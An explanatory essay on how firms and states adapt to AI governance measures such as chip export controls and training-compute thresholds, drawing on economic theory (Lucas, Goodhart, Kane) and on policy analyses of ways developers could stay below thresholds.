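# How firms and states adapt to AI governance measures and weaken them

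## What a governance lever is and how the regulated party can respond

Governments try to influence the development of artificial intelligence through laws, licences, reporting duties and limits on trade. The firms and states concerned adjust, and some of their adjustments make the measures less effective than intended. In an early example from October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require a licence for the sale to China of any chip that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had processing power at or above a set limit. A month later the American chip designer Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. Its transfer rate was 400 gigabytes per second, against 600 for the A100 that it replaced, as Lee reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced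 chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (2022). Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, the slower connection was enough to keep the A800 outside it.

A governance lever, or lever for short, is a single governance measure that its supporters expect to greatly change AI development or its risks. Examples are the limit on chip exports and a law that places safety duties on any developer whose model took more than a certain amount of computing to train. The regulated party is the firm or state whose behaviour the lever is meant to change. Strategic adaptation is a change in behaviour that the regulated party makes because of the lever and that reduces the lever's effect.

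In AI, the regulated parties are mainly developers that train large models, companies that sell chips, cloud firms that rent out computing, and states. The party with the legal duty is often not the one the government is worried about. Under the chip controls, Nvidia has to apply for the licence, but the stated aim is to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military purposes. The seller and the target can therefore each adapt, and they can start before a rule takes effect. When companies asked for longer notice of new controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire manufacturing equipment and stockpile components.

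### Compute as a proxy, and what an export control does

Both of the levers above act on compute, or computing power. To train a model, a developer passes a very large amount of data through it and adjusts its internal values until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The common unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens total compute to the distance a car has travelled; chip speed then corresponds to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

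Regulators would like to measure how dangerous a model is, but nobody can do that before the model exists. Training compute can be measured, so it serves as a proxy. The justification comes from scaling laws. As developers increase training compute, along with the amount of data and the size of the model, the model's error on unfamiliar data falls smoothly and predictably. Its ability to do practical tasks also improves, but less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

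Compute also has practical advantages, which Heim (2024) sets out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and a cloud firm can check it without seeing the design of the model or the data. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10²⁵, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim also argues that compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts it to escape a rule will generally end up with a less capable and less risky model. He notes that this assumes the architecture and the algorithm stay the same. A developer that can improve its methods, or obtain capability from something other than training, can cut training compute without ending up with a less capable model.

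The proxy has other weaknesses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that techniques developers apply after the main training run can raise capability by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and in some cases a twentyfold increase. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took a minimal amount compared with a large language model. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim regards compute as one of the best measures available, but he thinks a threshold should only trigger a closer look at a model, and other evidence should determine which rules apply to it. Much of the disagreement is about whether lawmakers will limit thresholds to that use and update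 them.

An export control acts earlier, on the supply of chips. Sellers can still export controlled chips with a licence, but under the 2022 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most applications for China with a presumption of refusal. The rule identified chips by performance rather than by name. A chip's processing power was the number of trillions of operations it could perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit was 4,800. A chip reached the limit with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The controls also covered some foreign-made chips whose production relied on American software or technology. A published formula lets honest sellers check whether a chip is controlled, but it also lets designers work out how to keep a chip below the limit.

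### Four kinds of response

Firms adapt mostly because of cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to their development costs. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has reason to shed duties to save money while staying within the letter of the law to avoid fines.

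**Avoidance** is adaptation that stays within the letter of the rule. For example, a Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may rent time on them in a data centre in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has since moved to close this route with an interim rule, CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Yew and her colleagues study a form of avoidance that they call "avoision", which is conduct that complies with the text of the law, runs contrary to its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. Their examples under the AI Act are mostly hypotheses, since firms were still working out their response and the researchers found little documented conduct. They rely instead on precedents from other industries. Chrysler, for example, designed a small vehicle for 2001 with a distance between the wheels that made it a "light truck"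 under American environmental rules, which were less demanding for trucks than for passenger cars.

**Evasion** is adaptation that breaks the rule and depends on escaping detection. A dealer who sells controlled chips into China without a licence evades the control. Tom's Hardware, in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, mentions continuing claims of black-market sales in the same passage as cloud rental, but black-market sales are harder to study. Chinese server makers advertised the A800 on their websites, whereas chip smugglers hide what they do, so the scale of smuggling has to be estimated. Evasion calls for inspectors and penalties rather than the better drafting that can stop avoidance.

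**Substitution** means reaching the same end with an input that the lever does not cover. A developer might train a smaller model and let it do more computing each time it answers a question. Computing done when people use the finished model is called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. Another substitute for training compute is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Substitution is usually lawful, so it overlaps with avoidance. It differs in that lowering the threshold may not stop it, because the developer has moved to a quantity that the threshold does not measure. Training is a one-time expense, whereas a developer pays for extra inference with every request, so replacing training with inference is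 most attractive for models with few users or with customers who will pay more for better answers.

Seed producers made a similar move when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. According to Yew and her colleagues, they turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce plants that had much the same qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified.

The remaining response is **changing the rule**. A regulated party can keep its conduct as it is and try to change what the law covers, often through the meaning of a single word. Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed policies that would cover an AI system only where it is a "controlling" factor in a "consequential decision". Yew and her colleagues point out that the company could then argue that its own systems, which collate signals about applicants, are not covered. Rules also change for other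 reasons, and a change that suits a firm does not prove that the firm caused it. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department rewrote the performance limits in its chip controls to capture Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge licence applications for certain chips.

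### Telling adaptation apart from other changes

Not every change that follows a rule is a strategic response to it. Technical progress may carry a firm below a threshold it never thought about. Some firms do not know what the rule requires, and many simply comply as intended. The test for strategic intent is whether the party would have acted the same way without the rule. If so, its conduct is not adaptation, no matter how much it weakens the lever.

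Ignorance is usually easy to classify on this test, though harder to prove. An exporter that ships a controlled part because it has never heard of the control would have shipped it without the control too, so its breach is not strategic. Ignorance can also lead firms to do more than a rule requires. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the 2022 rule was so complex that many firms would not know whether they were following it, or would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade as well. The bureau disputed that only a few experts could understand the rule, though it did simplify the calculations. A firm that over-complies has changed its behaviour because of the rule, but the change makes the rule's effect larger.

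The counterfactual test is not sufficient, because honest compliance also passes it. A developer that starts reporting serious incidents because the AI Act requires it would not have done so without the Act, but this is the change the Act is meant to produce. We also have to ask whether the change works against the lever's purpose. The answer depends on how one states that purpose, and the parties may state it differently.

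The A800 illustrates this. Nvidia almost certainly built it because of the rule. The company offered it to customers in China as an alternative to the A100 and put it into production in the same quarter in which the Commerce Department added the A100 to the control list, and a chip maker has little other reason to slow down a product for one country. People disagreed about whether the chip defeated the rule's purpose. Nvidia said in 2022 that it met the government's "clear test", and a year later still described its work as "compliant" and in line with "clear guidelines", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'* (2023). Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they were to "redesign a chip around a particular cut line" and so enable China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day",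 as Fortune (2023) reported. The 2022 rule supports her reading, since it gives limiting China's ability to develop AI as an aim. The A800 was therefore avoidance, but the rule kept some of its effect. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight who thought that Nvidia had designed the chip to avoid the restrictions, also called it a clear step down for data centres in which thousands of chips work together.

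Technical progress is the hardest of these to distinguish from strategy. Suppose a developer trained its last model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Nine months later, it uses better methods to train an equally capable model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold. This is not suspicious in itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that estimates the gain from better algorithms as equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, which matches the saving here. If the developer wanted the same capability with half the compute and would have stopped there without the rule, the rule did not affect its decision.

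Developers, however, have generally used the savings from better algorithms to train stronger models. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, even as algorithms improved. The right comparison is therefore with the model that the developer would have trained with its new methods if the threshold had not existed. If it had the chips and money for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but gave the run up to stay out of the Act's reach, that is adaptation. Heim's argument still applies in part, because the stronger model and its risks do not exist, but the presumption no longer covers a model as capable as its regulated predecessor. The developer may also have looked for the more efficient method because of the threshold. The test would then count the research itself as adaptation, but an outsider who saw only the finished model could not distinguish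 it from ordinary progress. Internal plans would help, as would a comparison with developers that the rule does not reach.

How a regulator should respond depends on why a model falls below a threshold. The AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its training-compute threshold in light of algorithmic improvements, and lowering it would bring back models that fell below it only because algorithms improved. But a developer that plans its training runs to stay below the threshold can do the same with a lower one.

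## Why a rule changes the behaviour it was based on

Between 1975 and 1977, long before the problem arose in AI governance, three economists described how regulated parties plan around rules. One drew on the failure of economic forecasts, one on British monetary policy and one on American bank regulation. Each account points to a different way a compute threshold could fall short of its intended effect, although later writers often treat the three as one.

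### Lucas: the forecast that leaves out the response

In the early 1970s, governments compared policies with the help of econometric models, which are sets of equations fitted to past data on how households and firms behaved. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) reduces the method to one line:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To predict a new policy's effects, the economist changes x and leaves θ alone. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions people made in light of the policy they expected. If the policy changes, their best decisions change and so does θ, so a model that fits the past perfectly can still wrongly predict the effects of a new rule. He therefore replaced the fixed θ with θ(λ), where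 λ describes the policy rule in force.

Lucas's clearest example is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of tax changes on investment as if firms expected each change to be permanent. But governments used the credit to fight recessions and meant it to be temporary, and a firm that expects a credit to lapse has good reason to buy before it does. Using a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a credit that came often and never lasted would increase the stock of equipment that firms wanted about seven times as much as a permanent credit would. For a credit that was off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He expected smaller ratios if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

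In this example, the response made the policy's effect stronger than forecast. Lucas's critique therefore covers more than strategic adaptation, which by definition weakens a lever. In his inflation example, the response weakened the policy. In past data, output rose when prices rose faster than people expected, because sellers partly mistook a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. A government that assumed this relationship was stable and kept inflation high would get no lasting gain in output, because sellers would come to expect the inflation.

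Lucas thought that economists could still forecast responses to a policy if it was a stable rule that everyone understood, and that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". The formula in the 2022 chip controls was such a rule, and anyone who knew it could have predicted something like the A800. Raimondo's later warning against such redesigns made forecasting harder, because Nvidia's next move then also depended on how much the company believed her.

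### Goodhart: the indicator that stops indicating

The second account came from the Bank of England, where Charles Goodhart was a monetary adviser. In 1971 Britain gave up direct ceilings on bank lending and tried to manage credit through interest rates and the markets. The Bank's equations for predicting how much money people would want to hold were "spectacularly wrong" in 1972, according to Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*. Other central banks were having similar trouble. Many had begun to guide policy by the growth of the money stock, and each chose the measure of money that had been most steadily related to national income, and hence to inflation.

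By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and the property crash. But in *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls noticing that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's 1997 restatement.

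Goodhart says he meant his law as a joke and based it on limited observation rather than on a theory like Lucas's. He does think it contains the core of Lucas's critique, because people who face a target have an incentive to change what they do to meet it. His law is also broader than the critique because it covers the authorities. Officials who have set a target want to show that they hit it, so they may change their own conduct, or ignore it when they see the regulated party manipulating the result.

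British banking shows how an indicator can stop reflecting what it was meant to measure. Banks had to hold a certain proportion of liquid assets, and the authorities hoped to restrain lending by making such assets scarce. But commercial bills, a form of company borrowing, counted as liquid. Goodhart (2014) points out in *Competition and Credit Control* that a bank could adjust its interest rates so that customers borrowed through bills instead of ordinary loans. The bank's ratio would improve although its customers had borrowed just as much. Under the earlier ceilings on lending, companies with an agreed overdraft could draw on it whenever they liked. They drew early when they expected tighter controls, so the threat of a control could bring forward the lending it was meant to prevent.

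Officials can make Lucas's error about a compute threshold even when Goodhart's problem doesn't arise. Suppose they count the models above 10²⁵ FLOP before a law takes effect and expect the same share to be above it afterwards. If some developers decide to train smaller and weaker models, the forecast will be too high, which is Lucas's error. Compute would still be a good guide to capability, because the smaller models are weaker. Goodhart's problem arises if developers hold compute down and raise capability by some other means. The correlation between compute and capability dates from a time when nobody had a legal reason to limit compute, and it could then weaken among the models closest to the threshold.

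### Kane: the regulator moves too

Lucas compares the economy under one rule with the economy under another. Kane, in *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, a 1976 lecture, describes how one rule leads to the next. A coalition that dislikes a market outcome gets a control imposed. The firms under the control look for loopholes or break the law. The control loses its effect, its supporters blame poor enforcement, and officials extend it to cover the new conduct. The firms then respond to the extended control in the same way. Kane (2011), in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, describes this cycle in Hegel's terms, with regulation as thesis, avoidance and lobbying as antithesis, and re-regulation as synthesis, which becomes the thesis of the next round.

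His main case is the American ceiling on interest rates for savings deposits, which dated from 1966. Congress and the regulators wanted to protect the profits of savings institutions and keep mortgages cheap. When market interest rates rose above the ceiling, savers had reason to take their money elsewhere. Institutions competed for deposits by giving away electrical appliances and flatware, so the regulators restricted gifts. They removed the ceiling on deposits of $100,000 or more, for short maturities in 1970 and for longer ones in 1973. To stop small savers from buying government debt instead, the authorities raised the minimum purchase. Money-market mutual funds then pooled small sums and invested them at the higher rates, and by December 1975 they held $3.7 billion.

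Kane also concludes from this history that controls tend to weaken with age, because firms need time to find good loopholes and tell others about them, and that adaptation creates groups with an interest in keeping the control. Mutual funds depended on the ceiling, since savers would have had less use for them if banks could pay market rates, and Kane expected the funds' lobbying to make the ceiling harder to repeal. The people who lost most were savers with too little money to join a fund.

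Kane's lecture argues against government control of credit, and he chose his two cases, credit controls and Prohibition, to support that argument. He does not count the controls that held, so his account shows that the cycle can happen and how, but not how often. He also says that evasion depends on public support for the rule. He objects to rules that forbid people to act on an incentive but leave the incentive in place, and has no objection in principle to taxes and subsidies that change what firms want to do.

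### The choice at a threshold

We can't predict from any of the three which developers will adapt to a compute threshold. For that we need to compare costs. A threshold creates a notch, a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in legal cost. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer goes from having none of the rule's duties to having all of them when a training run crosses that amount.

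The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute is worth $100 million to a developer, after it has paid for the computing, and that compliance costs $15 million no matter how far above the threshold the model is. Without the rule, the developer would have trained with C FLOP. If it stops at the threshold instead, it loses

$100 million × log₁₀(C / 10²⁵)

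and it will stop there if this is less than $15 million.

| Compute the developer wanted | Loss from stopping at 10²⁵ | Cost of compliance | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about $11 million | $15 million | stay under |
| 1.4 × 10²⁵ | about $15 million | $15 million | roughly equal |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | about $30 million | $15 million | comply |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | about $170 million | $15 million | comply |

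The point of indifference is where the logarithm equals 0.15, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵. Developers that wanted anything between the threshold and this point will train just under the threshold. A chart of all models by training compute would then have a pile just below the line, which economists call bunching, and a gap just above it. Further up, nothing would change. The developers at the frontier, who train the largest models, would comply, because a model small enough to escape the rule would be worth far less to them. (The next section takes up whether actual AI models bunch.)

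This result depends on the threshold being well below the frontier. If lawmakers set it at 4 × 10²⁶, the developer that wanted 5 × 10²⁶ would stay under the threshold because it would lose only about $10 million by doing so.

The width of the gap depends heavily on some of the assumptions. If compliance costs $30 million, the point of indifference rises to 2 × 10²⁵. If each tenfold increase in compute is worth $200 million, it falls to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, because a developer with more to gain from a stronger model is less inclined to avoid the rule. The example also assumes that the developer wanted all the compute it could get and was limited by chips or money. Suppose instead that the $100 million is the value before subtracting the cost of compute, and that the developer had chosen the size at which a little more compute would only just pay for itself. It would then lose very little by giving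 up the last part of the run. The developer that wanted 1.3 × 10²⁵ would lose about $1.4 million instead of $11 million, and the point of indifference would rise to about 2.6 × 10²⁵. A developer that wanted 5 × 10²⁶ would still lose about $127 million and would still comply.

Substitution changes the result much more. If the developer in the original example could recover 90% of the lost value by other means, such as distillation, at no cost, each tenfold reduction in compute would cost it only $10 million. It would then stay under the threshold even if it had wanted 3 × 10²⁶. The substitute would not be free in practice, so this is an upper limit on the effect. Still, the reassuring conclusion about the frontier holds only while a developer has no good replacement for training compute.

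### When breaking the rule is cheaper

A developer can also train above the threshold without telling anyone. The usual estimate of what this costs is the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction. A 10% chance of a $100 million fine has an expected cost of $10 million. A developer that cares only about money will compare the value it loses by staying under the threshold, the cost of compliance, and the expected penalty, and choose the option that costs least. The table below, again with invented numbers, applies this comparison to the developer that wanted 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the one that wanted 5 × 10²⁶.

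| Chance of detection | Sanction | Expected penalty | Developer wanting 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Developer wanting 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $10 million | evades | evades |
| 12% | $100 million | $12 million | stays under | evades |
| 20% | $100 million | $20 million | stays under | complies |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 million | stays under | complies |

Doubling the chance of detection has the same effect here as doubling the fine. Either change makes the large developer comply. The small developer stops breaking the law by switching to a lawful option that costs less than compliance, so no increase in enforcement will make it comply. If officials want it to comply, they have to make compliance cheaper or move the rule's threshold.

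In practice, a higher chance of detection deters small firms more than a higher fine does, because a firm with $100 million in assets can lose no more to a fine of $200 million than to one of $100 million. A very large training run is probably also harder to hide than a small one, which would make the large developer's expected penalty higher than the table shows. And many firms obey laws they could profitably break, out of conviction or because they would lose customers. The calculation is therefore better for predicting whether a change in enforcement will increase or reduce evasion than for predicting how many firms will evade.

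### Measured responses in other fields

Economists have measured bunching where a legal threshold depends on something that the state already records. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and unusually many firms stay just below that size. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They added the labour laws to a standard model of how firms choose their size, fitted the model to the data, and used it to calculate the sizes firms would have had without the laws. They found that the laws cost firms the same amount as a 2.3% tax on labour.

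That cost grows with the size of the firm, whereas the compliance cost in the invented example is a fixed sum. A fixed sum soon becomes trivial for a large developer, but a cost that rises with the scale of training would also give developers well above the threshold a reason to train less.

The number of firms just below 50 employees is not enough to show how much damage the laws do. In an earlier version by Garicano and colleagues, which used data from 2002 to 2007, the loss was below 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely and more than 5% if they could not fall. Workers lost the most and small firms gained the most, so most of the cost did not fall on the firms that visibly adjusted their size to the threshold.

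Japan's fuel-economy standards have led car makers to build heavier cars. The required mileage falls in steps as a vehicle's weight rises, so a manufacturer whose car narrowly fails can comply by improving the engine or by making the car heavier. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee compared the weights of cars on the Japanese market with the smooth distribution expected without the steps. They estimated that manufacturers had added weight to about 10% of vehicles, by 110 kilograms on average. When the government moved the steps, the weights at which cars clustered moved too, which largely rules out the possibility that engineers simply favoured certain weights. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the added weight worked against the purpose of the standards.

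Both cases support the notch model's basic prediction, but the method is hard to apply to AI. France has enough firms near 50 employees for a researcher to fit a smooth curve to the sizes on either side and see where the actual counts depart from it. Only a few developers can train a model near 10²⁵ FLOP, so the absence of two or three models just above the threshold may be chance.

Compute is also harder to observe than a payroll or the weight of a car, because outsiders have to estimate it unless the developer publishes a figure. In the example above, developers adapt if they wanted to use up to 1.4 times the threshold. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that took 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP may appear well above the threshold, and one that took 1.5 × 10²⁵ may appear below it. These errors would blur the pile just below the threshold and the gap just above it, even if every developer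 in that range had adapted.

The largest difference is speed. The French threshold stayed where it was while economists collected thirteen years of data. A developer whose training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, the rate for notable models, would pass from 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about three months. Staying under the threshold might therefore be worthwhile for one model but not for the next. Rapid change may also favour the regulated party. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) proposed that bank managers adapt better than their regulators, and that faster and less predictable change speeds up the banks' responses while slowing the regulators'. He offered this as a hypothesis to explain American banking in the 1960s and 1970s. If it also holds for AI, developers will find new ways around a threshold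 before officials have enough data to recognise the old ones.

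## Training below a compute threshold

A developer planning a large training run faces legal thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP under American state law. How easily it can stay below them depends on which computing legally counts as training and how much capability it can gain from computing that doesn't count.

### The rules in force

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that puts the model on the market must then evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission and protect it against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing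 the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, companies allocate computing for large runs well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. They can also use this knowledge to plan a smaller run that stays below it.

The cumulative count includes all the compute the developer uses before release to make the model more capable. The recitals mention pre-training (the main run), fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

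A model trained above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. When the provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. Article 51, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. A developer that stops at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore avoids the automatic duties, but may still face them if the Commission designates its model.

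Providers of general-purpose models have had obligations since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties for the largest general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*). The Commission may still change the 10²⁵ threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave less priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although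 experts and EU governments had urged one.

In the United States, California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts the compute used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning or other material change that the developer makes. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the law requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million. New York adopted the same threshold in its RAISE Act. Executive Order 14110 set a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but it was in effect only from October 2023 to January 2025.

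### Getting the same capability from less training

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could let a developer stay under a compute threshold and still build a model with the capabilities the threshold is meant to catch. All four also have ordinary uses, mainly to save money.

One way to stay below a threshold is heavy fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, and it adapts a model's abilities more than it extends them. But a developer could expand it into a second round of general training. For example, it could train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later continue with another 0.3 × 10²⁵. If a rule counts only the first run, the model stays below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, even though its training used 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total. Pistillo and Villalobos found this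 gap in the executive order, which did not say whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and Californian rules close it by counting the compute a developer uses to fine-tune its own model.

A gap remains when a second company does the fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos asked how much extra compute it takes to improve a model by more than chance would explain. They used a scaling law from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2% fall in error, about twice the usual scatter in the results, then requires 14.4% more compute:

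0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Pistillo and Villalobos therefore proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The EU's threshold for modified models is one third, more than twice as high. By the same formula, a company that stayed just under one third could reduce a model's error by about 4% without becoming its provider. This estimate is rough, because the formula describes general training. If one company trained a model with 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an unconnected company added 0.25 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, yet on the wording of the test neither would acquire the systemic-risk duties automatically. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, which a rule based on percentages would miss.

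Reusing an existing model saves more compute. A developer can distil its own strong model into a smaller one. Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use a trained agent to train a new one faster. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute to as little as about a tenth, so a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP might take 0.5 × 10²⁵.

A tenfold saving in compute is near the top of a wide range, and the evidence for it is mixed. In one set of cited experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another cited example, TinyBERT, is 7.5 times smaller than the language model it learned from, but that figure measures size, not training compute. The figures for kickstarting and reincarnation come from reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error. Reincarnation cut compute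 by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, but by a factor of two to five when it had to do better. A developer that wants to surpass its last model will therefore probably save less than tenfold.

These savings also leave out the compute used to train the first model, the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market, and sell a distilled model that falls below the threshold. The EU's count should include the compute the teacher uses to generate training data, since the recitals list synthetic data, but it is unclear from them whether the teacher's own training counts. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models. Either change would work only if regulators could find out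 about models that companies keep to themselves.

In model expansion, the developer adds untrained parts to a small trained model and trains the enlarged model, which learns faster because some of it already works. This saves an estimated 20% to 76% of training compute. The highest figure comes from an image-recognition model; the same method saved 39% on the language model BERT and 60% on a small GPT model. Even a 40% saving would reduce a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 0.9 × 10²⁵. The EU's cumulative count probably includes the compute used to train the small model, but it isn't adjusted for the saving.

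The remaining technique is to use more inference, for example by having a model generate many answers and select the best. In one mathematics test, ten times as many attempts improved the results as much as five times the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference can usually get the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. Beyond that, performance tends to level off, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times as much inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

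Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a similar rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute would be only a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. Ord agrees with Pistillo and Villalobos, but their agreement provides less support than two independent analyses would, because both rely on a 2023 study by Villalobos and David Atkinson.

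Ord's main reservation is that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help. A model of GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute. But he also thought developers were quickly increasing the amount of compute models could use before reaching the plateau. OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Cost is another limit. To make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, a developer would have to use at least a hundred times as much compute on every request, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that this may not be economical.

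Inference is also hard to write into a threshold. Training compute is a property of the model, but the amount of inference depends on who uses the model and for what, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, for models given extra training to benefit from large amounts of inference, though he expects it to be more complicated and less clear-cut. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total.

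Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures for all four techniques come from experiments not designed to measure savings in training compute. Many of the models in those experiments were small. The estimates also cover each technique separately, so we cannot multiply them to find how much a developer would save by combining several.

### Deciding which computing counts

Better accounting rules could close some of these gaps. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles. The most important is to count all the compute a developer spends on a project, including data preparation, teacher models and versions it trains and then abandons. The paper gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but left out the training of R1,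 a more powerful model from which V3 had partly learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a count that would also leave out abandoned versions.

Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, with the duties applying to any developer that crosses either one. A developer can reduce its compute by paying people to write training data, or reduce its costs by having a model generate the data, but doing both is harder. They would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners could not avoid the duties by dividing a training run between them. This rule would not cover the two unconnected companies in the earlier example.

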